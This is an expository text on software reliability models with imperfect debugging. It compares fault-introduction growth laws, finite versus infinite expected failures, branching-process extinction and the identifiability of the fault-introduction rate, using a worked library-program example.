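In Ohba and Chou's model, each repair adds β faults, so the expected fault content rises quickly at first and then levels off as repairs slow down. This is exactly Pham and Zhang's levelling-off curve with c equal to the initial number of faults, a equal to c·β/(1 − β), and α equal to (1 − β)b. If half of the library's repairs add a fault, then c = 100, a = 100 and α = 0.025, and with no learning the two models give the same m(t) at every moment. Pham and Zhang's model can therefore represent repairs that each add a constant average number of faults, provided that number is below one. Even without learning, new faults slow down because fewer failures are left to repair.

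### The three growth laws on the library program

The three laws can be compared fairly by giving each 100 initial faults, a constant detection rate of b = 0.05 per week, and α = 0.005 per week. In Pham and Zhang's version, a is also set to 100, so the fault content eventually doubles. Each law then adds about half a fault in the first week.

| Weeks of testing | No new faults | Linear | Exponential | Levelling off |
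|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 92.6 | 109.3 | 111.2 | 107.7 |
| 104 | 99.4 | 141.5 | 152.4 | 133.5 |
| 260 | 100.0 | 220.0 | 333.6 | 169.7 |
| 520 | 100.0 | 350.0 | 1,224 | 192 |

After a year, the three laws' predictions differ by fewer than four failures. The standard deviation of the count is about ten, so a single year's total can't distinguish between them. After ten years, the exponential law predicts more than six times as many failures as the levelling-off law. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on next month's forecast but a large effect on the program's estimated lifetime cost.

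At week 520, ten faults remain in the linear program, fewer than one in the levelling-off program, and 122 in the exponential program. The exponential program's remaining faults fall from 100 to about 15 around week 84, then start to rise, and pass 100 again around week 480. Failure counts alone from the first year and a half would give a manager little warning of this rise.

Estimates of α from real records are often close to zero. System T, a network-management system at AT&T, produced 22 failures in 14 weeks of testing. Song and Chang fitted the exponential version to the first ten weeks and got α = 0.00001 per week, which implies that the program gained practically no faults. Their a and b matched the Goel–Okumoto values to three decimal places.

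They also fitted Pham and Zhang's curve to the same ten weeks. The formula they printed is missing a b, and their predictions match that printed version. The omission doesn't change the shape of the curve, but it changes what the constants mean, so the constants need converting. After conversion, the program starts with about 12.5 faults, gains about six in ten weeks, and would eventually gain 74. New faults account for about a third of the failures under this curve, compared with none under the other one.

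Pham and Zhang's curve also predicted weeks 11 to 14 better than the exponential version, with a total squared error of 3.8 against 7.6. But it has five parameters for ten data points. A logarithmic curve not based on any theory of faults predicted better than both, with an error of 1.2.

The other record came from a module of the US Navy's tactical data system, in which testers and users found 34 faults. Song and Chang estimated α at 0.00327 per period, or about two and a half new faults over the 25 periods they fitted. The extra parameter hardly improved the fit, but it reduced the squared error over the next four periods from 12.6 under Goel–Okumoto to 6.2. In those four periods, a user found one fault and testers found two more in a later round of testing, which Song and Chang take as a sign that somebody had reworked the module in between. Three failures are weak evidence, but they are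 consistent with the idea that new faults follow changes to the code.

### Faults that arrive when nobody edits the code

The main objection to this whole family of models is that their fault content grows with time even when nobody changes the code. Song and Chang list, as an assumption of the exponential model, that new errors can enter when programmers remove old ones, but a·e^(αt) has no term for removals. If the library's testers find nothing for a week and the programmers don't open the code, the model still adds half a fault. A program that nobody touches doesn't usually acquire defects, though it can if the library changes its lending rules and the old code becomes wrong.

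The curve can be defended as describing only an average. If programmers make repairs at a fairly steady pace, assuming that new faults also appear at a steady rate is a tolerable approximation for a few months of testing. It is inaccurate over longer periods, because repairs become rarer as the program improves, but the growth of the linear and exponential curves does not slow.

A better defence is that while testers work through the lending program and faults are repaired, other programmers add new code, such as a reservations page, support for a new type of barcode, or a rule the council has just approved. This code has its own faults, which arrive at a pace set by the development plan. On this reading, a(t) follows the amount of code written, and the three growth laws correspond to three kinds of project.

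The library program started with about one fault per hundred lines. If new code has the same density, half a fault a week means 50 new lines a week. Linear growth then describes a small team that adds features at a constant pace. Such a team adds 26,000 lines to the original 10,000 in ten years. The exponential law describes a program that grows in proportion to its size, reaching about 135,000 lines in ten years. The levelling-off law suits a project that is winding down, with the program approaching 20,000 lines. A team can use its version history to check which law its program's growth resembles, without any failure data.

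*New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) offers some support for separating the two sources of change. Its failure rate formula includes the probability that a repair removes a fault, the probability that a repair adds one, and a further factor for the changing needs in each round of development. The support is limited because this factor only scales the effect of past repairs, whereas the models here add new faults to the program on a schedule.

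If the development reading is right, α measures how fast the program grows, and a high α need not mean bad fixes. This reading is limited, though, because many teams freeze a program before release and allow only repairs from then on. A model that ties new faults to repairs is the more natural choice during a freeze.

A change in the amount of testing can show which kind of model a project needs. Suppose the library doubles its testing, so that b rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Under the linear law, the program still gains 26 faults in a year, because new code arrives at the same rate. If new faults come from repairs, with β = 0.5, the yearly gain rises from 73 to 93, because testers find more faults and programmers make more repairs. Many teams change the size of their test team partway through a project, and the two predictions differ enough to be worth checking when that happens.

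### Curves with more complicated shapes

In each of the three laws, the rate at which faults arrive either stays level, rises steadily or falls steadily. Several recent papers argue that real projects are less regular. *A General Imperfect Software Debugging Model Considering the Nonlinear Process* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2014) treats fault introduction as a nonlinear process, in which the total number of faults introduced doesn't grow in a straight line.

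The same group developed this further the following year. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *An imperfect software debugging model considering log-logistic distribution fault content function*, criticize earlier models for assuming that the introduction rate per fault is either constant or always falling. Theirs can rise and then fall. They build the fault content from the log-logistic distribution, a standard curve in statistics for the time until something happens. Its cumulative form is

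(t/s)^k / [1 + (t/s)^k],

where s is the time by which half of the events have happened and k controls the shape.

Suppose 100 new faults will eventually arrive in the library program, with s = 52 weeks and k = 2. About 6 arrive in the first quarter of the year, 14 in the second, 16 in the third and 14 in the fourth. Another 30 arrive during the second year. This curve would suit a project in which programmers make small corrections in the first weeks, rebuild large parts of the program in the middle, and then wind down. None of the three simpler laws can produce this rise and fall in the arrival rate.

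Wang and Wu (2016), in *Study of the nonlinear imperfect software debugging model*, argue for a nonlinear curve because debugging depends on the working environment, resources, and the skills and psychology of the people doing it, all of which can change during a project. They report that their model fits and predicts better than the traditional models, with or without perfect repair. Their reasons are plausible, but they support a varying rate rather than any particular curve. For example, a tired team might introduce more faults towards a deadline, while a team that gets extra staff might introduce more at the start.

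Liao, Chiang and Liao (2025), in *Imperfect Debugging Software Reliability Model with Exponential and Linear Characteristics*, propose two models that combine Yamada's two kinds of growth in one fault content function and let the detection rate vary. They report that these models predict more accurately than existing models in their numerical examples.

Such claims are common and deserve some caution. A curve with more parameters can fit a record more closely whether or not faults arrived in that pattern, and people who propose a model usually choose the records that test it. Prediction is a harder test than fit, and better predictions count in a model's favour. But a record such as System T's lists only each week's failures, not when the faults behind them entered the code, so even a very good forecast is weak evidence about the shape of a(t).

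## Checking whether the expected number of failures is finite

After a year of testing, a program whose failures will eventually stop can have nearly the same failure record as one whose failures never will. To tell them apart from their equations, a modeller takes the limit of m(t), the expected number of failures by time t, as t goes to infinity, and computes R, the number of faults added per fault removed. Both are needed because the expected total can be infinite even when every repair is perfect, and finite even when the program is getting worse.

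### The limit of m(t)

*A Study on Markov Process Modeling for Software Reliability Assessment* (Li, 2023) follows Kuo and Yang in calling finite-failure models type I and infinite-failure models type II. A model can be type II even if its failure intensity falls towards zero. The intensity falls towards zero in both the Goel–Okumoto and logarithmic Poisson models. The expected number of failures approaches a finite limit, *a*, in the Goel–Okumoto model, but in the logarithmic Poisson model the intensity falls so slowly that the expected number grows without limit.

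When repairs add the faults, the expected total number of failures is finite only if β is below p, in which case m(t) has the ceiling a/(p − β). It grows linearly when β = p and exponentially when β is above p.

Even when β is above p, the number of failures in any finite period is finite. For a process whose rate depends on the number of failures so far, Li's condition for this is that the reciprocals of the successive rates add up to infinity. For the library program with p = 1 and β = 1.1, the rate after n failures is 0.05 × (100 + 0.1n) on average. Its reciprocal shrinks like 1/n for large n, so the reciprocals add up to infinity.

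Before applying this test to a published formula, it helps to check what p stands for. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) gives the failure rate in Goel and Okumoto's imperfect-repair model as [K − p(i − 1)]λ, where K is the starting number of faults and i − 1 is the number of failures so far. The paper describes p as the probability of imperfect debugging, but then a team whose repairs never failed would have p = 0, and its failure rate would stay at Kλ forever. The formula makes sense only if p is the probability that a repair succeeds.

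When the fault content a(t) grows as a set function of time, the failure rate is b(t)[a(t) − m(t)]. If a(t) levels off, m(t) rises to the same level. If a(t) grows without limit, so does m(t). If m(t) instead stayed below some limit, the gap between a(t) and m(t) would eventually exceed one fault and stay above it, so the failure rate would be at least b(t). Even a low steady failure rate would eventually push m(t) past that limit.

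Yamada's linear and exponential models are therefore infinite-failure models, even though the program starts with only 100 faults. So are the two models by Liao and colleagues that combine linear and exponential growth, unless their detection rate falls to zero. Pham and Zhang's curve levels off at c + a, so its expected number of failures is finite, as is that of the log-logistic curve.

The argument for time-driven models assumes that testing never fades out. Suppose the library cuts its testing by about 5 per cent a week, so that b(t) = 0.05·e^(−0.05t). All its testing then amounts to 20 weeks at the original pace. If repairs add no faults, the total stops at 63 failures and 37 faults remain. If the program also gains half a fault a week, the total is still finite, about 71 failures, but the number of faults in the program grows for ever.

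Tests that miss part of the code have a similar effect. Gokhale, Philip and colleagues, in *A Non-Homogeneous Markov Software Reliability Model with Imperfect Repair*, start from a model in which

m(t) = aK·c(t).

Here c(t) is the share of possible fault sites that the tests have reached, and K is the chance that a test detects a fault at a site it reaches. Since c(t) can't exceed 1, m(t) can't exceed aK. If K is 0.9 and the library's tests never reach more than 80 per cent of the sites, the total stops at 72 failures and 28 faults remain. A finite limit is therefore a good sign only if testing continues and can reach all of the code. The same group, Gokhale, Philip and colleagues, claims in *Unification of Finite Failure Non-Homogeneous Poisson Process Models through Test Coverage* that the earlier Poisson models with a bounded m(t) are all special cases of this model.

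### Faults added per fault removed

An infinite expected number of failures isn't always a problem. *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985) allows a program to have infinitely many faults, each with its own detection rate and each repaired perfectly. The expected number of failures in any finite period is still finite as long as the rates have a finite sum.

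One of his examples uses detection rates in a geometric sequence, a pattern that Nagel observed in debugging experiments. Suppose the most visible fault has a detection rate of one per week, and each later fault has half the rate of the one before. Each time the total testing time doubles, the testers expect about one more failure. The expected number of failures therefore grows without limit, even though no repair adds a fault and R is zero throughout.

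*A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) also uses this pattern, and defends its infinite number of faults by pointing out that repairs can add new faults or fail to remove old ones. This argument is insufficient, because failed removals alone leave the expected number of failures finite, at a/p, and added faults make it infinite only once β reaches p. Miller gives a better defence by proving that a program with infinitely many faults is a good approximation to one with a large but finite number.

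R distinguishes an unlimited supply of rare faults from repairs or new code that keep refilling the stock. In the repair-driven models it is β/p at every moment. In the time-driven models with p = 1, R over a short period is the rate at which the program gains faults divided by the rate at which programmers remove them. Write x for the number of faults remaining and a′(t) for the slope of the fault content. Then

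dx/dt = a′(t) − bx and R = a′(t)/(bx).

The long-run value of R depends on the growth law:

- **Linear growth.** The program gains faults at the constant rate aα. The stock settles where removals match additions, so bx = aα and R = 1. The number of faults left is aα/b, which is 100 × 0.005/0.05 = 10 for the library program. Programmers never clear these ten, however long they work.
- **Exponential growth.** The program gains faults at the rate aα·e^(αt), and after the early months the stock grows in the same proportion. Putting x = X·e^(αt) into the equation gives αX = aα − bX, so X = aα/(α + b) and R = 1 + α/b. For the library program R is 1.1.
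- **Levelling off.** The program gains faults at the rate aα·e^(−αt). If α is below b, the same method gives X = aα/(b − α) and R = 1 − α/b, or 0.9 for the library program. If α is equal to b or above it, new faults die away at least as fast as programmers can clear the stock, and R falls to zero.

Testers who learn along Pham, Nordmann and Zhang's curve end up with the same values, because their detection rate approaches b.

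R takes a long time to reach these values. The table uses the same figures as the earlier comparison of the three laws.

| Week | R, linear | R, exponential | R, levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 52 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 104 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| Long run | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

R measured at any point in the first year would be below 1 under all three laws, but in the exponential program it passes 1 at about week 84, when the stock of faults starts to rise.

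The linear case is easiest to understand if the new faults come from new code, which the programmers write at 50 lines a week with one fault per hundred lines. In the first week they remove five faults, so they write ten lines per removal. As the program improves, they remove faults less often but still write 50 lines a week, with the same proportion of faults. Once they remove only one fault every two weeks, they write 100 lines per removal. Those lines contain one new fault, so R has risen to 1.

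R can be above 1 because a program is growing, even if the quality of its code is no worse. In the exponential program the remaining faults approach a fixed share of the fault content, α/(α + b), or about 9 per cent. If the code grows in step with the fault content, the density of remaining faults falls from one per 100 lines to one per 1,100 lines and stays there. The program has more and more faults because it is getting bigger, so users who run all of it will meet more failures.

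Faster testing doesn't change which side of 1 R ends up on. If the library doubles its testing, so that b = 0.10, the linear program's residue falls from ten faults to five, and R still approaches 1. In the exponential program, the long-run R falls from 1.1 to 1.05, and no amount of testing can bring it down to 1. In the repair-driven models, b doesn't appear in R, so faster testing only makes the same repairs, good and bad, happen sooner.

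If the starting stock is finite and b is constant, the total is finite when the long-run R is below 1 and infinite when it is above 1. When the long-run R is exactly 1, the total can be either, so the check starts with the limit of m(t). Linear growth, for example, has an infinite total. The log-logistic fault content has a finite total, but its long-run R is still 1 because its new faults tail off so slowly that the number removed each week nearly matches the number added.

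### Finite models that look infinite

In the repair-driven models, the failure intensity is ab·e^(−(p−β)bt). It falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value after a time of

1/((p − β)b).

With b = 0.05, this is 20 weeks for perfect repair and 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, for p = 1 and β = 0.95.

With β = 0.95, the library program's expected total is 2,000 failures, but the cumulative count rises almost in a straight line during a one-year test. The intensity starts at 5 failures a week and is still 4.4 a week at the end of the year. The expected count is 126 failures in the first half of the year and 118 in the second. The standard deviation of the difference between the two halves is about 16, even with only Poisson variation, so the expected drop of eight failures is hard to detect. A program at β = 1, which never improves, could easily produce a similar record.

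Over four years the expected counts are 458 in the first half and 353 in the second, and the difference of 105 is nearly four times its standard deviation. Until then, the library would have been repairing the program without knowing whether the repairs were making progress. As a rough guide, failure counts alone can't show that a total is finite until testing has lasted about half of the time scale 1/((p − β)b), and one full time scale would be safer. The time scale depends on β, so an engineer can't calculate it in advance without other evidence about the repairs.

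Differences in detection rate among faults also make it harder to separate finite from infinite models. Miller describes a family of curves in which the shape parameter s determines whether the expected total is finite. If s > 0, m(t) is proportional to 1 − (1 + t/τ)^(−s), where τ sets the time scale, and has an upper limit. If s = 0, m(t) follows the logarithmic model. If −1 < s < 0, m(t) is proportional to (1 + t/τ)^(−s) − 1 and grows faster than the logarithm.

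With τ = 10 weeks and each curve scaled to give 92.6 failures by week 52, the expected total approaches about 555 failures for s = 0.1 and grows without limit for s = −0.1. Yet the two curves never differ by more than about four failures in the first year. A single value of s separates finite from infinite models, so a small error in estimating s can put a program in the wrong class.

### Whether the failures ever stop

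The limit of m(t) is an average over many possible histories of a program, but the library has only one program. Its managers may want to know whether the failures will stop, and under some models they are certain to stop even though the expected total is infinite.

In *Birth-Death and Bug Counting* (1983), Kremer pointed out that many models for counting bugs are special cases of a death process, a random count that can only fall. His birth–death process extends them by letting repairs add new faults at random. Gokhale, Philip and colleagues describe his process as a special case of their model, with instant repairs that each add at most one fault. Their model allows a repair to add several faults, but never more than the number repaired so far. That limit in effect prevents a program from having more faults than it had at the start.

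In *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process* (1948), Kendall solved the birth–death process for birth and death rates that vary over time in any way, and found the condition under which the population is certain to die out. He also showed that any desired curve of expected population size can be produced by many different birth–death processes. The expected number of faults therefore doesn't determine what happens to a particular program.

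Branching processes give the simplest way to check whether the expected number of failures is finite. In a Galton–Watson branching process, each individual leaves a random number of offspring, independently of the others. Here the individuals are faults, and a fault's offspring are the fault itself, if its repair fails, and any new faults the repair adds. If a repair succeeds with probability p and adds β new faults on average, the average number of offspring is (1 − p) + β, which is below 1 exactly when β is below p.

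*Branching Processes* gives the main result, that extinction is certain exactly when the average number of offspring is at most 1. There is one exception, which is when every individual leaves exactly one offspring. For a program that testers keep testing, the cases are:

| Average number of faults a repair leaves behind | Expected total of failures | Do the failures stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (β < p) | Finite | Certainly |
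| Exactly 1 on average, varying from repair to repair | Infinite | Certainly |
| Exactly 1 every time | Infinite | Never |
| Above 1 (β > p) | Infinite | Possibly |

The second row looks like a contradiction. Suppose every repair in the library program removes its target, half of the repairs add nothing, and the other half add two new faults. Each repair then lowers or raises the number of faults by one, with equal probability. (The same happens if half the repairs succeed cleanly and the other half fail and add one fault.) Sooner or later the count reaches zero by chance, and it stays there because a program with no faults has no failures and so no repairs.

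The software can take a very long time to become free of faults. The chance that one original fault and all its descendants are gone by week t is (bt/2)/(1 + bt/2). The chance that all 100 original faults and their descendants are gone is this number raised to the power 100, which reaches one half after about 110 years.

Meanwhile the expected number of faults stays at 100, and the expected number of failures at five a week, for ever. These averages stay constant because a shrinking minority of programs have ever more faults. After a thousand years, about 93 per cent of such programs would have no faults, and the other 7 per cent would have about 1,350 each. An infinite expected number of failures therefore doesn't mean that a given program will keep failing for ever, though the distinction makes little practical difference to a library with a budget.

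When the average is above 1, the outcome depends heavily on the starting number of faults. Let q be the chance that the line of a single fault dies out. *T. E. Harris and Branching Processes* gives q as a solution of q = f(q), where f(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + … and pⱼ is the probability that a fault leaves j offspring. Galton and Watson found this equation but missed that the relevant solution in this case is below 1. If k faults are present at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is q^k.

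Suppose 45 per cent of repairs add no faults and 55 per cent add two, so that β = 1.1. The equation is then q = 0.45 + 0.55q², and its solution below 1 is q = 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the program starts with 100 faults, the chance that repairs ever remove every fault is about two in a billion. If it starts with five, the chance is 37 per cent. A team whose repairs add more faults than they remove on average can still clear a small program by luck, so a few successes on small programs are poor evidence that R is below 1.

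The branching argument applies only when repairs are the only source of new faults. Under linear growth, a program can reach zero faults and then gain another from new code. In the long run, the number of faults remaining in the library program has a Poisson distribution with mean ten, so the chance that it has none at any given moment is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000.

### Why the Poisson count is too narrow

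A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, a feature Li calls unusual and "without apparent empirical interpretation". Because real repairs follow the failures that actually happen, the true spread at week 52 was about twice the Poisson spread when β was 1. The gap can be much wider over a program's whole lifetime.

Suppose each repair removes the fault it targets and, with probability 0.95, adds one new fault. Suppose also that the starting number of faults is Poisson with mean 100. Each starting fault begins a chain of faults that testers find and repair in turn until a repair adds nothing. The length of a chain has a mean of 20 and a variance of 380.

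For a Poisson number of independent chains, the variance of the total is the average number of chains times the mean of the squared chain length. This gives

100 × (380 + 20²) = 78,000,

so the standard deviation is about 279. The mean is 100 × 20 = 2,000, and a Poisson count with that mean has a standard deviation of about 45. The real spread is more than six times as wide.

Dependence between repairs causes the difference. Each additional fault at the start leads to about 20 more failures, and a repair that ends a chain early prevents all the failures that would have followed. The total therefore behaves like 100 groups of about 20 failures each, whereas the Poisson model treats the failures as 2,000 independent events. Uncertainty in the starting number of faults and in the chain lengths contributes about equally to the variance. With exactly 100 faults at the start, the standard deviation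 would still be 195.

Van Pul has a model that shows the dependence directly. Each repair deletes one fault and adds a Poisson-distributed number of new ones, whose mean is proportional to the size of the change in the code. With every change the same size and the symbols used here, the failure rate given the record so far is

λ(t) = ab·e^(−bt) + βb·Σ e^(−b(t − Tᵢ)),

where the sum covers the failures so far and Tᵢ is the time of the i-th. The first term is the Goel–Okumoto rate for the original faults. The second goes up by βb at each failure and then fades. With β = 0.95, each failure raises the expected rate by 0.0475 a week. The new faults from its repair cause 0.95 further failures on average, and with all their descendants they cause 19.

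This also relates β to the number of lines changed per repair. At one fault per hundred lines, β = 0.95 means that repairs change 95 lines on average. In van Pul's model, the break-even point for the library is 100 changed lines per repair, including lines changed to add new features at the same time. By this measure, most small corrections are well below the break-even point, and a repair that rewrites a whole module is well above it.

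Two teams with the same β can also have very different spreads. If σ² is the variance of the number of faults a repair adds, the variance of the lifetime total is

a·[σ²/(1 − β)³ + 1/(1 − β)²]

when the starting number is Poisson with mean a and p = 1. All the rows below have β = 0.95 and an expected total of 2,000 failures.

| How repairs add faults | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| Poisson model tied to expected failures | 45 |
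| One fault, with probability 0.95 | 279 |
| A Poisson number with mean 0.95 | 894 |
| Nineteen faults, with probability 0.05 | 3,709 |

The last row describes a team whose repairs are nearly always clean but occasionally break a shared routine that many programs call. Its m(t) is the same as in the other rows, so it passes the finiteness test with the same upper limit. Most programs maintained by such a team would have far fewer than 2,000 failures in total, but a few would have many thousands. Those few matter much more to a manager than the average does.

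The Poisson assumption causes little error when bad repairs are rare. If a repair adds at most one fault, the true variance of the total is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times the Poisson variance. The Poisson standard deviation is only 5 per cent too small at β = 0.05, but the true standard deviation is 1.7 times as large at β = 0.5. Li's thesis keeps the dependence by replacing the Poisson process with Markov processes whose rate depends on both the time and the number of faults found so far.

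The assumption is hard to check on real software because each program gives only one total. Miller shows that even with perfect repair, a single run can't show whether the starting number of faults was fixed or Poisson. Measuring how much the total varies takes many independent debugging runs of the same program. Nagel's experiments had 50 runs for each program, but van Pul says people rarely do this in practice because it takes so much time.

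## Fitting the model to failure data

The examples so far assume known constants, but in practice an engineer has only a record of failures and must estimate a, b and, if possible, β from it. The usual procedure is to check the record for a trend, choose a measure of time, fit the model, and test the fitted curve on failures held back from the fit.

### Checking for a trend

The Goel–Okumoto curve can only describe a program whose failure rate is falling. Huang and colleagues warn that fitting a model blindly may give meaningless results when the trend in the data differs from the one the model assumes. They check with the Laplace test, which compares the average time of the failures with the midpoint of the test. If n failures occur during a test of length T, and t̄ is the average of their times, then

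u = (t̄ − T/2) / (T/√(12n)).

If the failure rate is constant, u varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A value below −2 therefore indicates a falling rate, a value above 2 indicates a rising rate, and a value in between shows no clear trend.

For the library's one-year test, the midpoint is week 26. With perfect repair, the average failure time is about week 15.8 and u is about −6.5. With β = 0.5, u is about −4.4. With β = 0.95, the average failure time is week 25.4 and u is −0.6, so the engineer would usually find no trend even though the program is slowly improving.

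### Choosing a measure of time

Testers rarely work the same hours every week, and a change in hours can look like a change in the program's reliability. Suppose the library's testers work five hours a week for the first quarter and ten hours a week after that, and each remaining fault has a detection rate of 0.005 per hour. With perfect repair, they should see about 28 failures in the first quarter and 35 in the second. An engineer who counts failures by the week would think the program was getting worse, even though failures per hour of testing fell from 0.43 to 0.27.

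The remedy is to replace t in the model with W(t), the hours of testing up to time t:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−rW(t))),

where r is the detection rate per hour. If the team logs its hours, W(t) needs no model until somebody wants a forecast in calendar dates. Huang and colleagues use a logistic curve for it,

W(t) = H/(1 + c·e^(−gt)),

where H is the total number of hours the team will eventually spend, g sets the pace, and c fixes the starting point. They subtract W(0) so that the count begins at zero.

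The models were fitted to two failure records. The first, published by Ohba, covers 328 faults found in a database program over 19 weeks and 47.65 processor hours. The second, published by Wood, covers Release 1 of a Tandem Computers product, whose testers used 10,000 processor hours over 20 weeks and removed 100 faults. Wood transformed these figures to protect confidentiality. The Laplace statistic was negative throughout the Tandem test. The model that used a logistic curve for testing hours had the smallest squared error on both records.

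### Estimating the constants

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the constants that make the observed record most probable. For a Poisson process with exact failure times, the logarithm of that probability is

ln L = Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − m(T).

Substituting the Goel–Okumoto curve gives n·ln(ab) − b·Σtᵢ − a(1 − e^(−bT)). Setting the slopes in a and b to zero gives two equations:

a = n/(1 − e^(−bT)) and 1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1) = t̄.

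The second equation contains only b, and a computer can solve it quickly. For example, 93 failures at an average time of 15.8 weeks give b of about 0.05 and a of about 100.

As b grows from near zero, the left side of the second equation falls from T/2 towards zero. The equation therefore has a positive solution for b only if the average failure time is below T/2, which is exactly when the Laplace statistic is negative. Otherwise, a straight line fits better than any Goel–Okumoto curve.

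A record with a weak trend gives a very unstable estimate of the lifetime number of failures. With β = 0.95, the expected number of failures in the library in a year is 244, and the average time at which they occur has a standard error of about one week. An average of 25.4 weeks gives the correct lifetime total of 2,000 failures, while an average of 24.5 weeks gives about 830. An average of 26 weeks or more, which occurs in more than a quarter of such records, gives no finite total.

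AL-Saati shows the problem with real data from a 21-week test in which failures came at a nearly steady rate for much of the time. The fitted Goel–Okumoto model gives an eventual total of 4,546 failures, but only 44 expected during the test. The difference of about 4,500 is not a reliable forecast of the remaining faults.

*Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?* gives the likelihood for exact failure times and a slightly different one for weekly failure counts. In the weekly version, each count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the increase in m over that week. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that maximize the product of the weekly probabilities.

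Least squares is simpler than maximum likelihood. It picks the constants that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the cumulative failure count. But each cumulative count includes the failures from all earlier weeks, so a first week with unusually few failures by chance affects every later gap, and least squares treats those gaps as independent. Maximum likelihood on the weekly counts uses each failure only once.

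More elaborate models can have several candidate solutions. *Statistical Analysis of Software Reliability Models* (van Pul, 1993) has a chapter on this problem for the Littlewood model, a well-known alternative to Goel and Okumoto's. It helps to run the search from several starting points and compare the likelihoods of the solutions.

### Why failure times cannot reveal the introduction rate

The repair-driven model has the same m(t), and therefore the same slope λ(t), as a Goel–Okumoto model with total a/(1 − β) and rate (1 − β)b. The likelihood above depends only on m(t) and λ(t), so both models give every possible record the same probability, and no statistical method can choose between them, however long the record.

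The two versions of the library program compared earlier, one with a = 100 and β = 0.5 and the other with a = 200 and β = 0, describe the same failure record. Every other value of β from 0 up to 1 also has a matching a and b that describe this record, as in the rows below.

| β | Faults at the start, a | Detection rate, b | Average weeks to find a fault | Faults remaining at week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
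| 0 | 200 | 0.025 | 40 | 54.5 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 0.033 | 30 | 40.9 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.05 | 20 | 27.3 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.25 | 4 | 5.5 |

An analyst who reads the fitted 200 as the initial number of faults implicitly assumes the top row. The failure forecast, the current failure rate (1.36 a week in every row), the chance of a month without failures, and the date when failures will drop to one a week are right whichever row is true, as long as the team keeps working the same way.

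The forecast goes wrong when the team changes how it makes repairs. Suppose that from week 52 a second programmer checks every fix, and no fix adds a new fault. The number of failures still to come then equals the number of faults remaining, shown in the last column. The extra checking prevents about 27 failures if β = 0.5 but none if β = 0, and the manager cannot tell from the failure record which to expect.

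A changing detection rate does not help. Write B(t) for the total of b(t) from 0 to t. With removal probability p, the solution is

m(t) = [a/(p − β)]·(1 − e^(−(p−β)B(t))).

In Zhang, Teng and Pham's formula, multiplying a and p − β by any number s and dividing the detection rate by s leaves the curve unchanged. The formula has six constants, but a failure record can determine at most four quantities from them: a/(p − β), c(p − β), and the two constants that shape the learning curve.

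The failure data can sometimes show whether β is above or below 1. If b is constant and β is above 1, failures become more frequent, and the Laplace statistic tends to be positive. But the same pattern appears when testers are learning or working longer hours, so this inference requires their skill and hours to stay steady.

The proof strictly applies only to the Poisson version of the model. In van Pul's version, where new faults follow the actual failures, each failure raises the expected rate slightly, by an amount that depends on β. With β = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the rate starts at 5 a week and each failure raises it by 0.025. This rise is very unlikely to be detectable in one program's record.

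Independent evidence about any one of the three constants would determine the other two. An old way to get such evidence is fault seeding, in which a test leader plants known faults and counts how many the testers find. The testers find planted faults at rate b, however good the repairs are. If the library plants 50 faults and the testers find 36 in 26 weeks, b is about 0.049, and a fitted rate of 0.025 then implies that β is about 0.49.

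Van Pul points out that planted faults are usually much easier to find than real ones. If the testers found them twice as fast, this calculation would give β = 0.5 even if every repair were perfect. Records of what each repair changed and broke are better evidence.

### An estimate of one new fault per hundred repairs

Huang and colleagues relaxed the assumption of perfect repair by giving each removal a constant probability, β, of introducing another fault. For reasons of space, they fitted the new version only to Ohba's record, using maximum likelihood. In the model with logistic testing hours, the estimate of β was about 0.01, or one new fault per hundred removed, which would mean about three new faults among the 328 removals. The estimates for their other models were also close to zero, but not zero. They concluded that new faults tend to have a minor effect. The logistic-hours model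 had the lowest squared error under both perfect and imperfect repair.

Their main model has the form just analysed, with B(t) equal to r times the testing hours. The best fit with β free is therefore identical to the best fit with β = 0, and equally good fits exist at β = 0.3 and β = 0.9. The estimate of 0.01 can't have come from the failure data. It probably reflects where the numerical search started or stopped, and any change in the quality of fit must also have come from the search. The method Huang and colleagues describe for calculating confidence limits doesn't work with three free constants. It inverts a matrix that measures how sharply the likelihood curves in each direction, but this matrix has no inverse because the likelihood is constant along the line of equivalent values.

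The scaling argument fails for their delayed S-shaped model, in which testers learn as they go. A single constant sets both how fast the testers learn and how good they become, so β changes the shape of the curve. This makes it possible to estimate β, but the estimate depends on one constant governing both, and we can't check that assumption from the failure counts.

The same paper mentions Ohba and Chou's finding that about 14 per cent of the fault removals during an observation period would introduce new faults. For the library program, a rate of 0.01 implies about 1 extra failure over its lifetime, and a rate of 14 per cent implies about 16. If Ohba and Chou's figure also came from fitting a constant-rate curve, it is no better supported than the 0.01.

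Huang and colleagues also cite Yin and others, who argued that new faults matter little while many old ones remain and become important only in a mature program. That fits a program that gains faults on a schedule, where the number added per fault removed rises as fewer faults remain. With a constant β, a repair adds the same number of faults on average in the first week as in the last.

### When new faults follow the calendar

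The proof does not cover Yamada's linear and exponential models. Under linear growth, the library's failure rate settles at half a failure a week, while a Goel–Okumoto rate always falls to zero. No choice of a and b makes the two curves equal, so a long enough failure record will distinguish them and allow α to be estimated.

A year of failure data is not enough to tell the three growth laws apart. Their totals at week 52 differ by fewer than four failures, well within chance variation. A Goel–Okumoto curve with a = 129 and b = 0.036 also stays within 1.4 failures of the linear curve throughout the year.

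The Akaike criterion accepts an extra constant only if the constant raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Even if the library's faults follow the linear law, the law's true advantage in log-likelihood over that Goel–Okumoto curve averages only about 0.1 after a year. The criterion would then usually choose the wrong model, which is reasonable because the record contains too little evidence to justify the extra constant.

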